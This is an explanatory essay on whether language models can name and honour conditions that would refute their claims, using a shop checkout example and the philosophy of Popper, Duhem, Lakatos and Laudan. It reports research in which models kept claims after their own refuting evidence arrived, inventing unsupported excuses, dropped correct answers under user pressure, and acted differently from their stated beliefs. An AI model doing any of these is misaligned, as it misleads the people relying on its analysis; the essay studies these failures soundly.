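# Can language models state conditions that would refute their own claims?

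## Claims, refutation conditions and language models

A refutation condition is an observation that would count strongly or decisively against a claim. Scientists state such conditions before they run experiments, and the philosopher Karl Popper made openness to refutation the mark of a scientific claim. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write refutation conditions too. When asked what would prove it wrong, a model nearly always gives an answer, which usually looks sensible. How useful the answer is depends partly on the claim and partly on what the model does when it is shown the evidence.

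Suppose an online shop introduces a redesigned checkout page in six of the ten countries where it sells and keeps the old page in the other four. Sales in the six fall by 12 percent. The owner gives a language model the figures for those six countries and asks what happened, and the model answers that the redesign caused the fall. When the owner asks what would show otherwise, the model writes that its claim would be wrong if sales fell as much in the countries that kept the old page.

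This is a good answer by ordinary standards. If the page caused the fall, the four countries without it should not have had one, provided nothing else affected them at the same time. A similar fall there would suggest a cause common to all ten, such as a price rise or a slow month. The shop also already has the figures, so anyone can check.

### Two questions in one sentence

"I would be wrong if" can introduce what would show a claim false (a refutation condition) or what would actually make the model withdraw it (a retraction condition). An analyst can assess a refutation condition without running the model, because it depends on the claim's subject matter, such as shoppers, countries and checkout pages. A retraction condition depends on the model's behavior, so someone has to give the model the evidence and see what it does.

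Suppose the figures for the other four countries arrive, and sales fell by 12 percent there as well. The model replies that a courier strike must have hit those four, and that the redesign still explains the fall in the other six. There may have been a strike, but the model had no report of one, and it kept its claim despite the observation it had said would refute it. Something like this happens when models run investigations on their own. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 25,000 such runs in which refuting evidence led to a revised belief in only 26 percent of cases.

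A model may also abandon a claim when no evidence has counted against it. The owner supplies no new figures and just types that it probably wasn't the page, and the model apologizes and blames the season. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to agree with a user rather than because of evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a paper on Hume and causal learning, cites earlier experiments in which assistants sometimes dropped correct answers after a user disagreed, and in which performance fell after a simple request for reassurance. It concludes that we can't safely infer from a model's first answer that the model has a settled commitment to it.

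A mismatch between the two conditions need not be a fault, because nobody can list everything that would change their mind. A careful analyst who had named only the four-country comparison would also withdraw the claim on learning that someone had misread the sales records. The mismatch is a fault when the stated condition is met and the model keeps the claim, or when the model withdraws the claim for reasons that have no bearing on it.

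### How a model comes to write the sentence

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict how a document continues from its opening, according to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The model handles text as tokens, which are mostly whole words and sometimes parts of words. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents* that patterns common in the training text become common in the output. That text includes academic papers and a large part of the web, where people often write what would change their minds and often compare places where something changed with places where it did not. A system that has learned those patterns can easily produce the sentence about the four countries, whether or not that sentence has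 any connection to what the system does later.

A pretrained model only continues documents. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on example instructions with good responses, then on people's preferences between answers, a step known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these later steps change the same weights, the numerical parameters inside the model, that encode its knowledge and skills, so there is no neutral core underneath. Raters plausibly like an answer that admits how it could be wrong, since it reads as careful. But a rater who compares two such answers does not see whether the model would stick to either of them when the sales figures come in three messages later, so preference training can reward a model for stating a refutation condition without checking whether the model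 would apply it.

A person who names a good refutation condition has very probably thought about the evidence. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this kind of inference fails for models. A short exam can test a person because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of predictable ways, which a good question reveals. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, and the same question then reveals much less. The researchers tested seven models, all now superseded, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and 40 percent of the time when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained an ABAB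 rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then recognized that they did not. Current models may have different failure rates, and the tasks did not include refutation conditions. The argument about exams still applies, so whether a model has thought about the evidence needs to be checked separately, even when it names a good refutation condition.

Bisht and colleagues make a related distinction. A trained scientist asks by default what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, and producing such text on request "is a different operation". That is true, but a model that raises the question only when prompted could still answer it well and act on the answer. Lin also warns against the opposite mistake of inferring that a model's output can't be of real use because it comes from next-token prediction. The wording of the sentence doesn't settle the matter either way.

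### Context, weights and what counts as a belief

When the owner pastes the four-country figures into the chat, they enter the context, the text that the model processes before it produces its next words. The model's weights don't change, because changing them takes further training, and ordinary use involves none. Lin distinguishes both the weights and the context from external storage, such as chat logs or user profiles, which a product may insert into a later context. So even if the model gives up the checkout claim in this chat, it will probably blame the redesign again in a new chat that has only the original six countries' figures and no stored record of the old one.

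Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe this as a difference between a model, meaning a set of weights, and an instance, meaning those weights plus a particular text in the context. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. The same model, with the same six figures, might therefore put 90 percent on the redesign in one chat and 60 percent in another. Evidence that would lead the model to abandon the claim in the less confident chat may not do so in the other.

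Experimenters use a model's answer, stated probability or action as a measurable substitute for belief. They record it before and after new evidence enters the context, and the change they measure is the update. Whether a model believes anything in the way a person does is a separate question.

The model's answer is the simplest thing to check. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two opposed statements or rate their agreement from 0 to 100, then asked them again after a debate or a long reading. In the shop example, the corresponding check is whether the model still names the redesign as the cause.

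A stated probability gives finer detail. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models the results of biological experiments one at a time and asked after each for the probability that a hypothesis was true. They measured each update as a change in log-odds:

update = logit(p after) − logit(p before), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

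If the model gives the redesign a probability of 80 percent before it reads the four-country figures and 50 percent afterwards, the odds have fallen by a factor of four, from 4:1 to 1:1. A drop from 50 to 20 percent also reduces the odds by a factor of four, so the two updates are equal on this scale. Experimenters can therefore compare models that started with different probabilities.

Another test is what the model does, such as whether it puts the old page back when it can edit the shop's site. Geng and colleagues gave models tools to choose from and had another model judge which position each choice implied.

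These measures can disagree. After the debates, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and its behavior in 40.6 percent, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9 percent and its behavior in 40.0 percent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, give three examples from a maze-like grid in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. These examples show that such a split can happen, but not how often. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran a more systematic test on medical diagnosis. They asked for a probability in one context and a decision in another, and found that the decision helped to predict the true diagnosis even after they accounted for the probability. The decisions therefore drew on information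 that the stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder found much the same trend. They collected 16 different judgments and decisions from each model on each case. For the best models, they got over 90 percent as much predictive power from a single stated probability as from all the other responses combined. The stated probability is therefore a good substitute for the other responses when a strong model makes a one-off decision.

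A model's current estimate is a poor guide to how it will respond to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models either a written-out record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many came up heads and tails. Both carry the same information about the coin, so an ideal reasoner would treat them alike. The study selected cases where a model's estimates from the record and the summary agreed to within 0.02, then added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In four of six models, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one. In a fifth model, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far. The difference nearly vanished when models reasoned first and wrote the counts into the context.

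Coin tosses are very different from checkout pages, but the finding is relevant to retraction conditions. Two chats in which the model puts 80 percent on the redesign may need quite different amounts of contrary data before the model retracts its claim, and the 80 percent does not show how much each would need. A model that states a retraction condition is predicting its own revisions, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a model can do this better than an observer who sees only the text.

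### Informative and ritual conditions

A stated condition is informative if it is testable, bears on the claim, and helps an observer predict when the model will change its answer. A condition that has the right form but fails at least one of these criteria is ritual, a term that does not imply bad faith.

A condition is *testable* if someone could make the observation it describes and tell whether the result matches. The four-country comparison is testable, although the margin and period for "as much" must be set before anyone looks at the figures. "I would be wrong if the real cause lay deeper in customer psychology" is not testable, because nobody could say which finding would meet it.

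An observation *bears on the claim* if it is less probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an equal fall in the other four countries would occur 5 percent of the time if the redesign caused the damage, and 60 percent of the time if something else caused it. The ratio is then 1 to 12. Someone who started at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, should end at odds of 1 to 3, which is 25 percent. The condition "I would be wrong if some customers liked the new page" is much weaker. Some customers like almost any page, so the ratio is close to one and finding them should change that person's confidence very little.

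*Predictive of the model's updates* means that an observer who has read the condition forecasts the model's changes of answer better than an observer who has not. A model that withdraws its claim under any pressure will also withdraw it when shown the four-country figures, and its withdrawal then gives the stated condition no support. The experimenter therefore also has to test whether the model keeps its claim when given irrelevant remarks or weak evidence. There is also little reason to trust a model's forecast of itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behavior with an average correlation of only 0.24, even when they could see the exact test questions. A different model predicted a model's behavior better than the model itself did when both were given the same record of its past behavior.

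The tests are independent of one another, as some possible answers about the checkout page show:

| Stated condition, and what the model then does | Testable | Bears on the claim | Predicts updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fell as much where the old page stayed; the model withdraws on seeing this and holds firm against mere doubt | yes | yes | yes |
| The same condition; the model sees the figures and keeps the claim | yes | yes | no |
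| Some customers liked the new page; the model withdraws on reading their comments and holds firm otherwise | yes | hardly | yes |
| The real cause lay deeper in customer psychology; the model keeps the claim whatever the owner reports | no | unclear | no |

The same sentence about the four countries is informative when one model writes it and a formality when another does. A reader can judge from the text whether the condition is testable and bears on the claim, but has to run the model to find out whether the condition predicts anything about the model's behavior.

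## What makes a claim refutable: Popper and his critics

To judge a stated condition from its text, a reader needs an account of when an observation refutes a claim, and Popper's is the usual starting point. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of a book published in German in 1934, Popper proposed deciding whether a theory is scientific by asking whether experience could refute it. Many philosophers of his time looked instead at the evidence that supports a theory.

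### What a claim rules out

Suppose a chatbot tells a shop owner that every shop that adopts a certain checkout page loses sales. A single shop that adopts the page and loses nothing would contradict this claim, but a thousand that lose sales would not prove it, since the next one might do well. Popper calls this the asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. A statement about a single case can contradict a universal statement, but no number of them can entail it. The refutation relies on modus tollens, the rule of deductive logic that if a claim implies a prediction and the prediction is false, the claim is false.

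Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, uses the asymmetry to define falsifiability. A basic statement reports an observable event at a particular place and time, for example that a shop in Lyon adopted the page in May and sold as much in June as before. A theory's potential falsifiers are the basic statements that are inconsistent with it. The theory is falsifiable if it has at least one potential falsifier and is compatible with some basic statements. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has no potential falsifiers, because it is true whatever the weather. "It will rain here tomorrow" has some, so Popper counts it as empirical. The definition covers every conceivable basic statement, including false ones, so a claim can be falsifiable even if it is true or nobody tests it.

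Falsification is something people do, and Popper gave it separate rules. A few contrary reports are not enough to falsify a claim, because they may come from a typing error or a faulty instrument. He asked for a reproducible effect and a hypothesis describing it that has itself passed tests. People also have to accept the reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he compared this step to the work of a jury, which settles a question of fact by an agreed procedure, though a court can later quash its verdict. Logic may show that a claim is testable, but it does not determine whether anyone, in Popper's words, "exerts himself to test it".

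In Popper's terms, a refutation condition is a matter of logic, and what a speaker does once it is met is one of method. He left the question of how a person came to think of a hypothesis to psychology because he thought it had no bearing on the logic.

Falsifiability comes in degrees. Compare the forecast that sales will fall next month with the forecast that they will fall by 10 to 14 percent. Every result that contradicts the looser forecast also contradicts the tighter one, while a fall of 3 percent contradicts only the tighter one. Of the laws of nature Popper wrote that "the more they prohibit the more they say". The tighter forecast is also the less probable of the two, because it cannot come true unless the looser one does:

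P(sales fall by 10 to 14 percent) ≤ P(sales fall).

Popper therefore thought scientists should prefer theories that say a lot and survive testing, rather than the most probable theories, since a theory that says more is less probable. Laudan, whose *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) attacks Popper's whole project, points out that this way of comparing claims works only when one claim entails the other. It cannot rank a forecast about sales in Spain against one about returns in Norway.

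### Claims that fit badly

Much of what a chatbot writes has no potential falsifiers as it stands. One example is "There is a browser on which your new payment button doesn't work." If the site's owner tries forty browsers and the button works on all of them, the claim is still not refuted, because the button may fail on a forty-first browser or an old version of one of the forty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with "unicorns exist", since failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. The asymmetry is reversed for existence claims, because one failing browser proves the claim and no number of working ones refutes it. Laudan regards this as a defect in the criterion, because "there are atoms" is an existence claim and plainly belongs to science. In everyday cases, limiting where to look usually solves the problem.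 If "The button fails in the current version of Safari on an iPhone" is false, the owner could find that out within a minute.

Probability claims are harder to make refutable. If a model gives sales a 70 percent chance of recovering by March and they do not recover, the forecast is not refuted, because sales should fail to recover 30 percent of the time. Popper listed the rejection of probability statements among the problems that rules of method might solve, and such a rule is easy to write for a long series of forecasts. Suppose a model makes 100 independent forecasts at 70 percent. The owner can decide beforehand to reject the model's probabilities if fewer than 60 forecasts come true, which would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the probabilities were right. Such a rule helps little with a single forecast at 70 percent, although a single failure at 99.9 percent would be strong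 evidence against the forecast.

Chatbots are known for sentences like "The redesign may have contributed to some softness in certain markets." The words "may have" allow that it did not contribute, "some softness" fits a fall of any size, and the speaker can choose the "certain markets" afterwards. Popper had a similar complaint about psychoanalysis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with his example of two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other jumps in to save a child. A Freudian can explain the murder by repression and the rescue by sublimation, so neither act could count against the theory. Hedging is sometimes justified, because weak evidence supports only a weak claim. But when a model attaches a refutation condition to a hedged claim, the condition often belongs to a stronger claim that the model did not make. For example, an equal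 fall in the countries with the old page would be evidence against "the redesign caused the fall" but would barely weaken "the redesign may have contributed".

Some claims are value judgements, such as a chatbot's advice that "You should have asked your customers before changing the page." No sales figure contradicts a "should" on its own. Popper did not think this made such sentences meaningless. His criterion divides meaningful statements into falsifiable and unfalsifiable ones, and he admitted that value judgements had guided his choice of it, which he defended by pointing to its consequences. The advice probably also rests on a factual belief, perhaps that customers would have noticed the problem in a trial, and a trial could refute that belief. A good answer to "what would prove you wrong?" would give a condition that would refute the factual part and say that the rest is a judgement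 about whether asking was worth the delay.

### Where the blame can go

The original checkout claim, that the redesign caused the fall in sales in the six countries, is about one event. An equal fall in the other four countries does not strictly contradict it, because the redesign could have cut sales by 12 percent in the six while something else cut them by 12 percent in the other four. An analyst has to add assumptions to the claim to get a prediction about those four countries.

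Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, found the same situation in physics. The French physicist's argument runs as follows:

1. A hypothesis H yields a prediction P only together with auxiliary assumptions: (H and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ) implies P.
2. P turns out to be false.
3. Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂ … Aₙ is false.
4. The experiment does not show which one.
5. As far as logic goes, then, a person may keep H and give up one of the auxiliary assumptions.

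The inference in step 3 is Popper's modus tollens, applied to a whole group of statements. Duhem's main example is Franz Neumann's proposal about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. Otto Wiener predicted that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams would produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But the prediction also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibrations measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal is consistent with the result if potential energy measures it instead. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the condition of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and test each wheel.

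In the checkout case, P is that sales in the four countries did not fall by anything like 12 percent. The owner needs at least these assumptions to derive it:

| Auxiliary assumption | How it could fail | How the owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else cut sales in the four countries alone | A courier strike there | Delivery times and cancelled orders |
| Without the redesign, sales in all ten countries would have moved together | A holiday season ended in the four | The same months in earlier years |
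| Shoppers in the four saw the old page | A software error showed many of them the new one | Server logs |
| The redesign had no effect outside the six | Bad reviews from the six put off shoppers in the four | Dates and origins of the reviews |
| Both sets of figures measure the same thing | One counts orders and the other counts payments | A recount from the raw records |

When the model blamed a courier strike, it gave up the assumption in the top row. That reply is logically consistent, and an equal fall in the four countries does not force anyone to drop the redesign claim.

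Philosophers disagree about how far this freedom extends. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, applied the argument to all human knowledge. On this view, our statements meet experience "only as a corporate body", and a person can keep any of them by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, even by pleading hallucination or revising the laws of logic. Duhem's claim was narrower, despite the shared label "Duhem-Quine thesis". He was writing about physics, and thought the logic of testing was simpler in physiology, although he granted that a physiologist who reads a thermometer is also trusting a theory. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else.

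The shop owner has good reason to prefer the narrower thesis. If the logs, the delivery records, the reviews, the earlier years and the recount all turn out normal, the model can still suggest that someone forged the logs, but nothing plausible is left to blame. Quine did not expect people to go that far either, because he thought we naturally disturb our beliefs as little as possible. If we see something unexpected on Elm Street, we revise our beliefs about the houses there and leave logic alone.

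### When saving a claim is right

Popper had seen the problem. He wrote that nobody can ever conclusively disprove a theory, because it is always possible to call the results unreliable. He listed four ways to escape a refutation: add an auxiliary hypothesis just for that purpose, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist who derived the prediction. One of his notes gives an example of changing a definition. If someone makes the melting point of lead part of what "lead" means, then anything that melts at a different temperature isn't lead. A chatbot does the same if it responds to the four-country figures by saying that only a permanent loss of customers counts as a "real" fall.

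Popper's remedy was a rule that a scientist may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. A change that restores agreement with the facts without adding a new testable prediction is an ad hoc rescue. Popper did accept some small excuses, such as attributing an unrepeatable measurement to error.

Popper himself misapplied this rule in his own example of a bad rescue. The physicists Lorentz and FitzGerald had suggested that moving bodies contract, which would explain why the Michelson–Morley experiment did not give the result that the physics of the day predicted. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did, and Popper conceded the mistake in a note, adding that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special relativity. Since Popper could misjudge a famous case, a reader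 of chatbot answers should ask what else would follow if an excuse were true before calling it ad hoc.

Some attempts to save a theory from a failed prediction are also excellent science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Popper's favorable example, the orbit of Uranus. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planet did not move as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They used Newton's equations to calculate where it had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. If astronomers had dropped every theory after its first failed prediction, they would have discarded Newton's physics just before one of its greatest successes.

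The same move failed for Mercury, whose orbit also departs from the Newtonian prediction. Astronomers searched for a planet even closer to the Sun, which they named Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit without it. When someone first proposes an unseen planet, nobody can tell whether it exists. Proposing Neptune and proposing Vulcan were both legitimate because each proposal gave observers somewhere to look and could fail.

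The courier strike, like Neptune, is an unseen cause proposed to explain a deviation. It is a respectable reply if the model adds that parcels should have arrived late in the four countries and on time in the six, and that sales in the four should have recovered once the strike ended. If the model says only that "local factors" must have been at work, the owner has nothing to check and the rescue is ad hoc. Even the respectable reply differs from the Neptune case, because astronomers used Newton's theory to find the planet, so the discovery supported the theory. The redesign claim plays no part in finding a strike, so confirming one would remove the objection to the claim without supporting it. It would also mean that the four countries are no longer a clean comparison.

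Imre Lakatos built a general theory around cases like these in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). He thought the unit to judge was a research programme, a family of theories that changes over time. A programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's three laws of mechanics and his law of gravitation. When predictions fail, they instead adjust a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, for instance about how the atmosphere bends light. A programme is progressive if it leads to the discovery of facts that nobody expected. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 72 years, and it did. A programme is degenerating if its supporters invent hypotheses only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's example is Marxism, whose supporters explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution had happened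 in industrially backward Russia.

Lakatos remarked that if Popper had asked Newtonian scientists what would make them abandon Newton's theory, some would have been as much at a loss as some Marxists. So a person who can't say what would prove them wrong is not necessarily a dogmatist, at least when the claim belongs to the hard core of a large and successful theory. It is fair to expect an answer when the claim is not part of such a theory, such as a claim about one shop's checkout page.

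Lakatos did not think it dishonest to stay with a failing programme, as long as people keep an accurate public record of its failures. By that standard, a model could keep the redesign claim for a while after seeing the four-country figures, but it would have to say that the condition it had named was met. Lakatos also warned that his approach gives no "instant rationality", since a new programme may need decades before it predicts anything. An owner who must decide this week whether to bring back the old page cannot wait that long, but can check one auxiliary assumption about parcels in an afternoon. His question about new predictions therefore applies to small claims too, without the long wait.

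### Kuhn and Laudan

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that what scientists observe depends partly on the theory they already hold, so supporters of rival theories may report different things when they look at the same phenomenon (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If they cannot agree on what they saw, the observation refutes neither theory. Popper accepted that observation depends on theory, so in his account scientists decide together which basic statements to accept. That decision is often easy. For example, when Popper uses Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurements of how far starlight shifts when it passes the Sun, he assumes that supporters of Newton and of Einstein could both accept the readings.

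That reply works only if people agree, and they may not. In the shop example, the disagreement is minor. The owner may count a sale when a customer clicks "buy", while the accountant waits until the return period has ended, so sales in the four countries "fell as much" by one count but not by the other. They can settle this by choosing a definition before they look at the figures.

Kuhn also doubted that failed predictions explain why scientists change theories. Lakatos took him to mean that a scientific revolution is an irrational change of commitment, like a religious conversion, and answered that scientists have good reason to switch research programmes when theirs is degenerating and a rival is progressing. Popper's defenders reply that he was proposing how science ought to work, and that he never required anyone to abandon a theory at once when no better one was available. But the Internet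 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this proposal is much less attractive if scientists hardly ever choose between theories by crucial experiments. Claims like the one about the checkout page rarely lack an alternative, because an owner who gives up that explanation can immediately consider a price rise or a slow season instead.

Laudan's objection applies most directly to chatbots. He argues that, by Popper's criterion, flat-Earthers, astrologers and hunters of the Loch Ness monster all count as scientific if they can name "some observation, however improbable" that would change their minds. A model can easily meet that standard by writing that its claim would be wrong if the server logs showed that nobody in the six countries had ever opened the new page. Such logs would refute the claim, but everyone involved already knows that customers used the page, so the condition doesn't put the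 claim at risk.

Popper has a partial answer, because he never thought that naming a refuting observation was enough. A flat-Earther who says that a photograph from space would refute the belief, then calls one a fake when shown it, breaks Popper's rule against ad hoc rescue. Giving up the belief on seeing the photograph would be scientific behavior. As Lakatos had already noticed, this moves the test from the claim to the conduct of the person who makes it.

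Laudan concluded that philosophers should stop trying to separate science from pseudoscience and should instead ask whether particular claims have good evidence. Many kept trying, and Pigliucci reports that the debate is still active. Boudry, in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, describes a growing consensus that no single criterion is enough. A reader can judge a chatbot's answer about a checkout page without settling that dispute, because Laudan's distinction between testability and support holds either way. A claim can be testable and have failed every test. An owner who reads a good refutation condition learns how to check the redesign claim but gains no further reason to believe it.

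### What to ask of a single condition

Given Duhem's argument, it is unreasonable to demand a condition that would prove a claim false with certainty. An observation counts against a claim to some degree, which a likelihood ratio can express. A reader can still ask the speaker to give a condition that rules out something specific, to name the auxiliary assumptions it relies on, and to fix it before seeing the evidence.

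The checkout condition can meet all of these with some rewriting. Suppose that by "caused the fall" the model means that the redesign accounts for more than half of it, which is more than 6 of the 12 percentage points. If sales in the four countries fell by 6 percent or more, and the other six would have seen the same fall without the redesign, then the redesign accounts for at most 6 points and the claim is false. So the model could write:

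> I would be wrong if paid orders in the four countries that kept the old page fell by 6 percent or more over the same eight weeks. I assume that shoppers there saw only the old page, that no strike or holiday affected those countries alone, and that bad reviews from the other six countries did not put these shoppers off.

The figure of 6 percent prevents a later argument about whether a fall of 9 percent is "as much" as a fall of 12. The listed assumptions show the owner what to check along with the sales figures, and they limit in advance how the model can explain a failed claim. If the logs and delivery records are normal, those explanations are ruled out.

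The list will never be complete, because a prediction rests on more assumptions than anyone can write down. There may later be a good reason to blame something the list left out, such as an error in the sales records. Popper's rule helps here because it requires the new explanation to come with its own check. Until someone has made that check, the owner should treat the claim as refuted.

Popper also held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because only an observation made as a test can support a theory. The shop may already have the four-country figures on file, as long as the model has not seen them. If the figures are in its context and show a fall of 5 percent, a threshold of 6 percent is of little use, because a reader cannot tell whether the model derived it from the claim or fitted it to the result. The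 owner should ask for the condition first and paste in the figures afterwards.

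## Whether generated text makes a claim that can be refuted

Suppose the owner follows this advice. The model sets its threshold at 6 percent, the owner pastes in the figures, and paid orders in the four countries turn out to have fallen by 9 percent. The logs, delivery records and reviews are normal. The figures plainly refute the sentence on the screen, which attributed more than half of the fall to the redesign. But people who ask whether a chatbot was wrong often mean something other than the sentence. They may mean the model's disposition to produce it in response to certain prompts, or a commitment for which others can hold a person or a company to account.

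A false sentence stays false whatever the model writes next. The model's disposition to write it is like a habit, which can persist or change but can't be true or false. That disposition will probably persist in new chats. A commitment to the claim would oblige whoever made it to withdraw the claim or answer for it, but it isn't obvious that anyone made one.

### Knowledge without a knower

Popper's *Three Worlds* (1978) gives a reason to look at the sentence alone. Popper put physical things in world 1, mental states and experiences in world 2, and products of the human mind, such as theories, plays and plans, in world 3. A printed copy of *Hamlet* belongs to world 1, but the play itself belongs to world 3 because many different books and performances embody it. He also distinguished subjective knowledge, which consists of a person's expectations and other dispositions, from objective knowledge,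 which is the content of theories that someone has put into words, roughly what a translator tries to preserve.

Popper uses Einstein as an example to argue that this content is more than an aspect of somebody's thinking. Special relativity had consequences that Einstein had not thought of when he wrote his first paper on it in 1905. He deduced one of them, E = mc², later that year, and others may still be undiscovered. If the theory had been only Einstein's thoughts, it could not have had consequences that he had yet to think of. Popper adds that only contents can be true or false, or contradict one another. A "shaken belief" is a state of a person, but when we call a belief false, we mean that what the person believes is false.

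On this view the checkout sentence is as refutable as if an accountant had written it. Given the auxiliary assumptions, it is incompatible with a 9 percent fall in the other four countries. It also has consequences that the model never mentioned. For example, if the new page drove customers away, more of them should have given up at the checkout than before. The owner can work that out and test it without asking the model. Popper thought that putting an idea into words opens it to this kind of criticism, including from people who had no part in it.

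A critic could use the lecture to argue that a chatbot's sentence does not belong in world 3 at all. Popper defined world 3 as the products of the human mind, and his answer to whether computers can think was "an emphatic 'No'". He granted that they can work out the consequences of a theory, but only because people build and program them. Excluding the chatbot's sentence seems too strict even by Popper's own standards, because he allowed that the honeybee's dance has a content too if it really carries a message about where food is. Such a message would be false if there were no food there, even though no human mind produced it.

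*Knowledge as Code* (2026) extends Popper's idea from sentences to the models themselves. It counts a model's weights as a "knowledge medium", along with oral tradition, written language and code, because people can recover knowledge from them by prompting. But a book shows every reader the same sentences, while the same weights may produce different sentences from the same prompt. Popper's account works well for a sentence the model has already generated, but less well for the weights, which have no fixed text to refute.

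### Who is making the claim

Many philosophers think a sentence is an assertion only if a suitable speaker vouches for it. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), to assert something is to present oneself as being in a position to know it. A model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar leads the user to rely on a statement it has no grounds for. Others argue that models cannot assert anything because they lack the intention and belief that assertion requires. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously the view that chatbots assert, but also find the objections to it weighty.

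The objectors may be right, but this may matter less than they think. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests calling a model's output "quasi-assertion" if necessary, and points out that a speaker's mental states may play no part in how listeners gain knowledge from what they hear. It quotes a question about why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the new gate number either way. They can rely on it, though, because the airport connects the computer to its flight data and has to deal with the people who miss their planes, whereas a chatbot's explanation of a fall in sales has no comparable backing.

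Sometimes a company is responsible for what its chatbot says. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss "proxy assertions", which AI systems generate on behalf of people, and courts have begun to treat some chatbot statements similarly. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, describes a May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany against a cosmetic surgery clinic. The clinic's chatbot had told people that the clinic's two managing directors were "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title neither held. The court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), which compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision. The German ruling was not yet final in June 2026. If judges treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website, as DLA Piper expects, they can hold the company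 responsible for them without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that a commitment made in speech belongs to the particular speaker, so assigning it to the chatbot's owner leaves a gap. The objection has some force for refutation conditions. The clinic can correct its website, but it never told a patient what evidence would lead it to do so. In the checkout case, probably no company has agreed to answer for the model's theory about the redesign. If the shop's owner repeats the theory to investors, the owner has made a commitment and should withdraw the claim when the 9 percent figure comes in.

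A refutation condition can still be useful when nobody has made a commitment, because the owner can check the reasoning and the orders. An apology, by contrast, loses most of its point if nobody is sorry. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observe in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots routinely write text in the form of an apology, although there are reasons to doubt that they are the kind of agent that can apologize. A retraction condition is closer to an apology, because it is about what the speaker will do.

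### Speech that is indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" a technical meaning. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes him as saying that a bullshitter must try to deceive us about "his enterprise". The bullshitter wants us to think he is trying to get things right, but he does not care whether he gets them right. Unlike a liar, he need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them.

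In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the sense of text produced with indifference to truth. They reasoned that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so does not intend to tell the truth, or has the intentions its design suggests, and it is designed to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. They were confident only of a "soft" version of the charge, which does not require that ChatGPT intends to mislead anyone about what it is doing. If they are right, a model cannot sincerely state a condition that would refute its claim, because a sincere speaker would care whether the condition was met.

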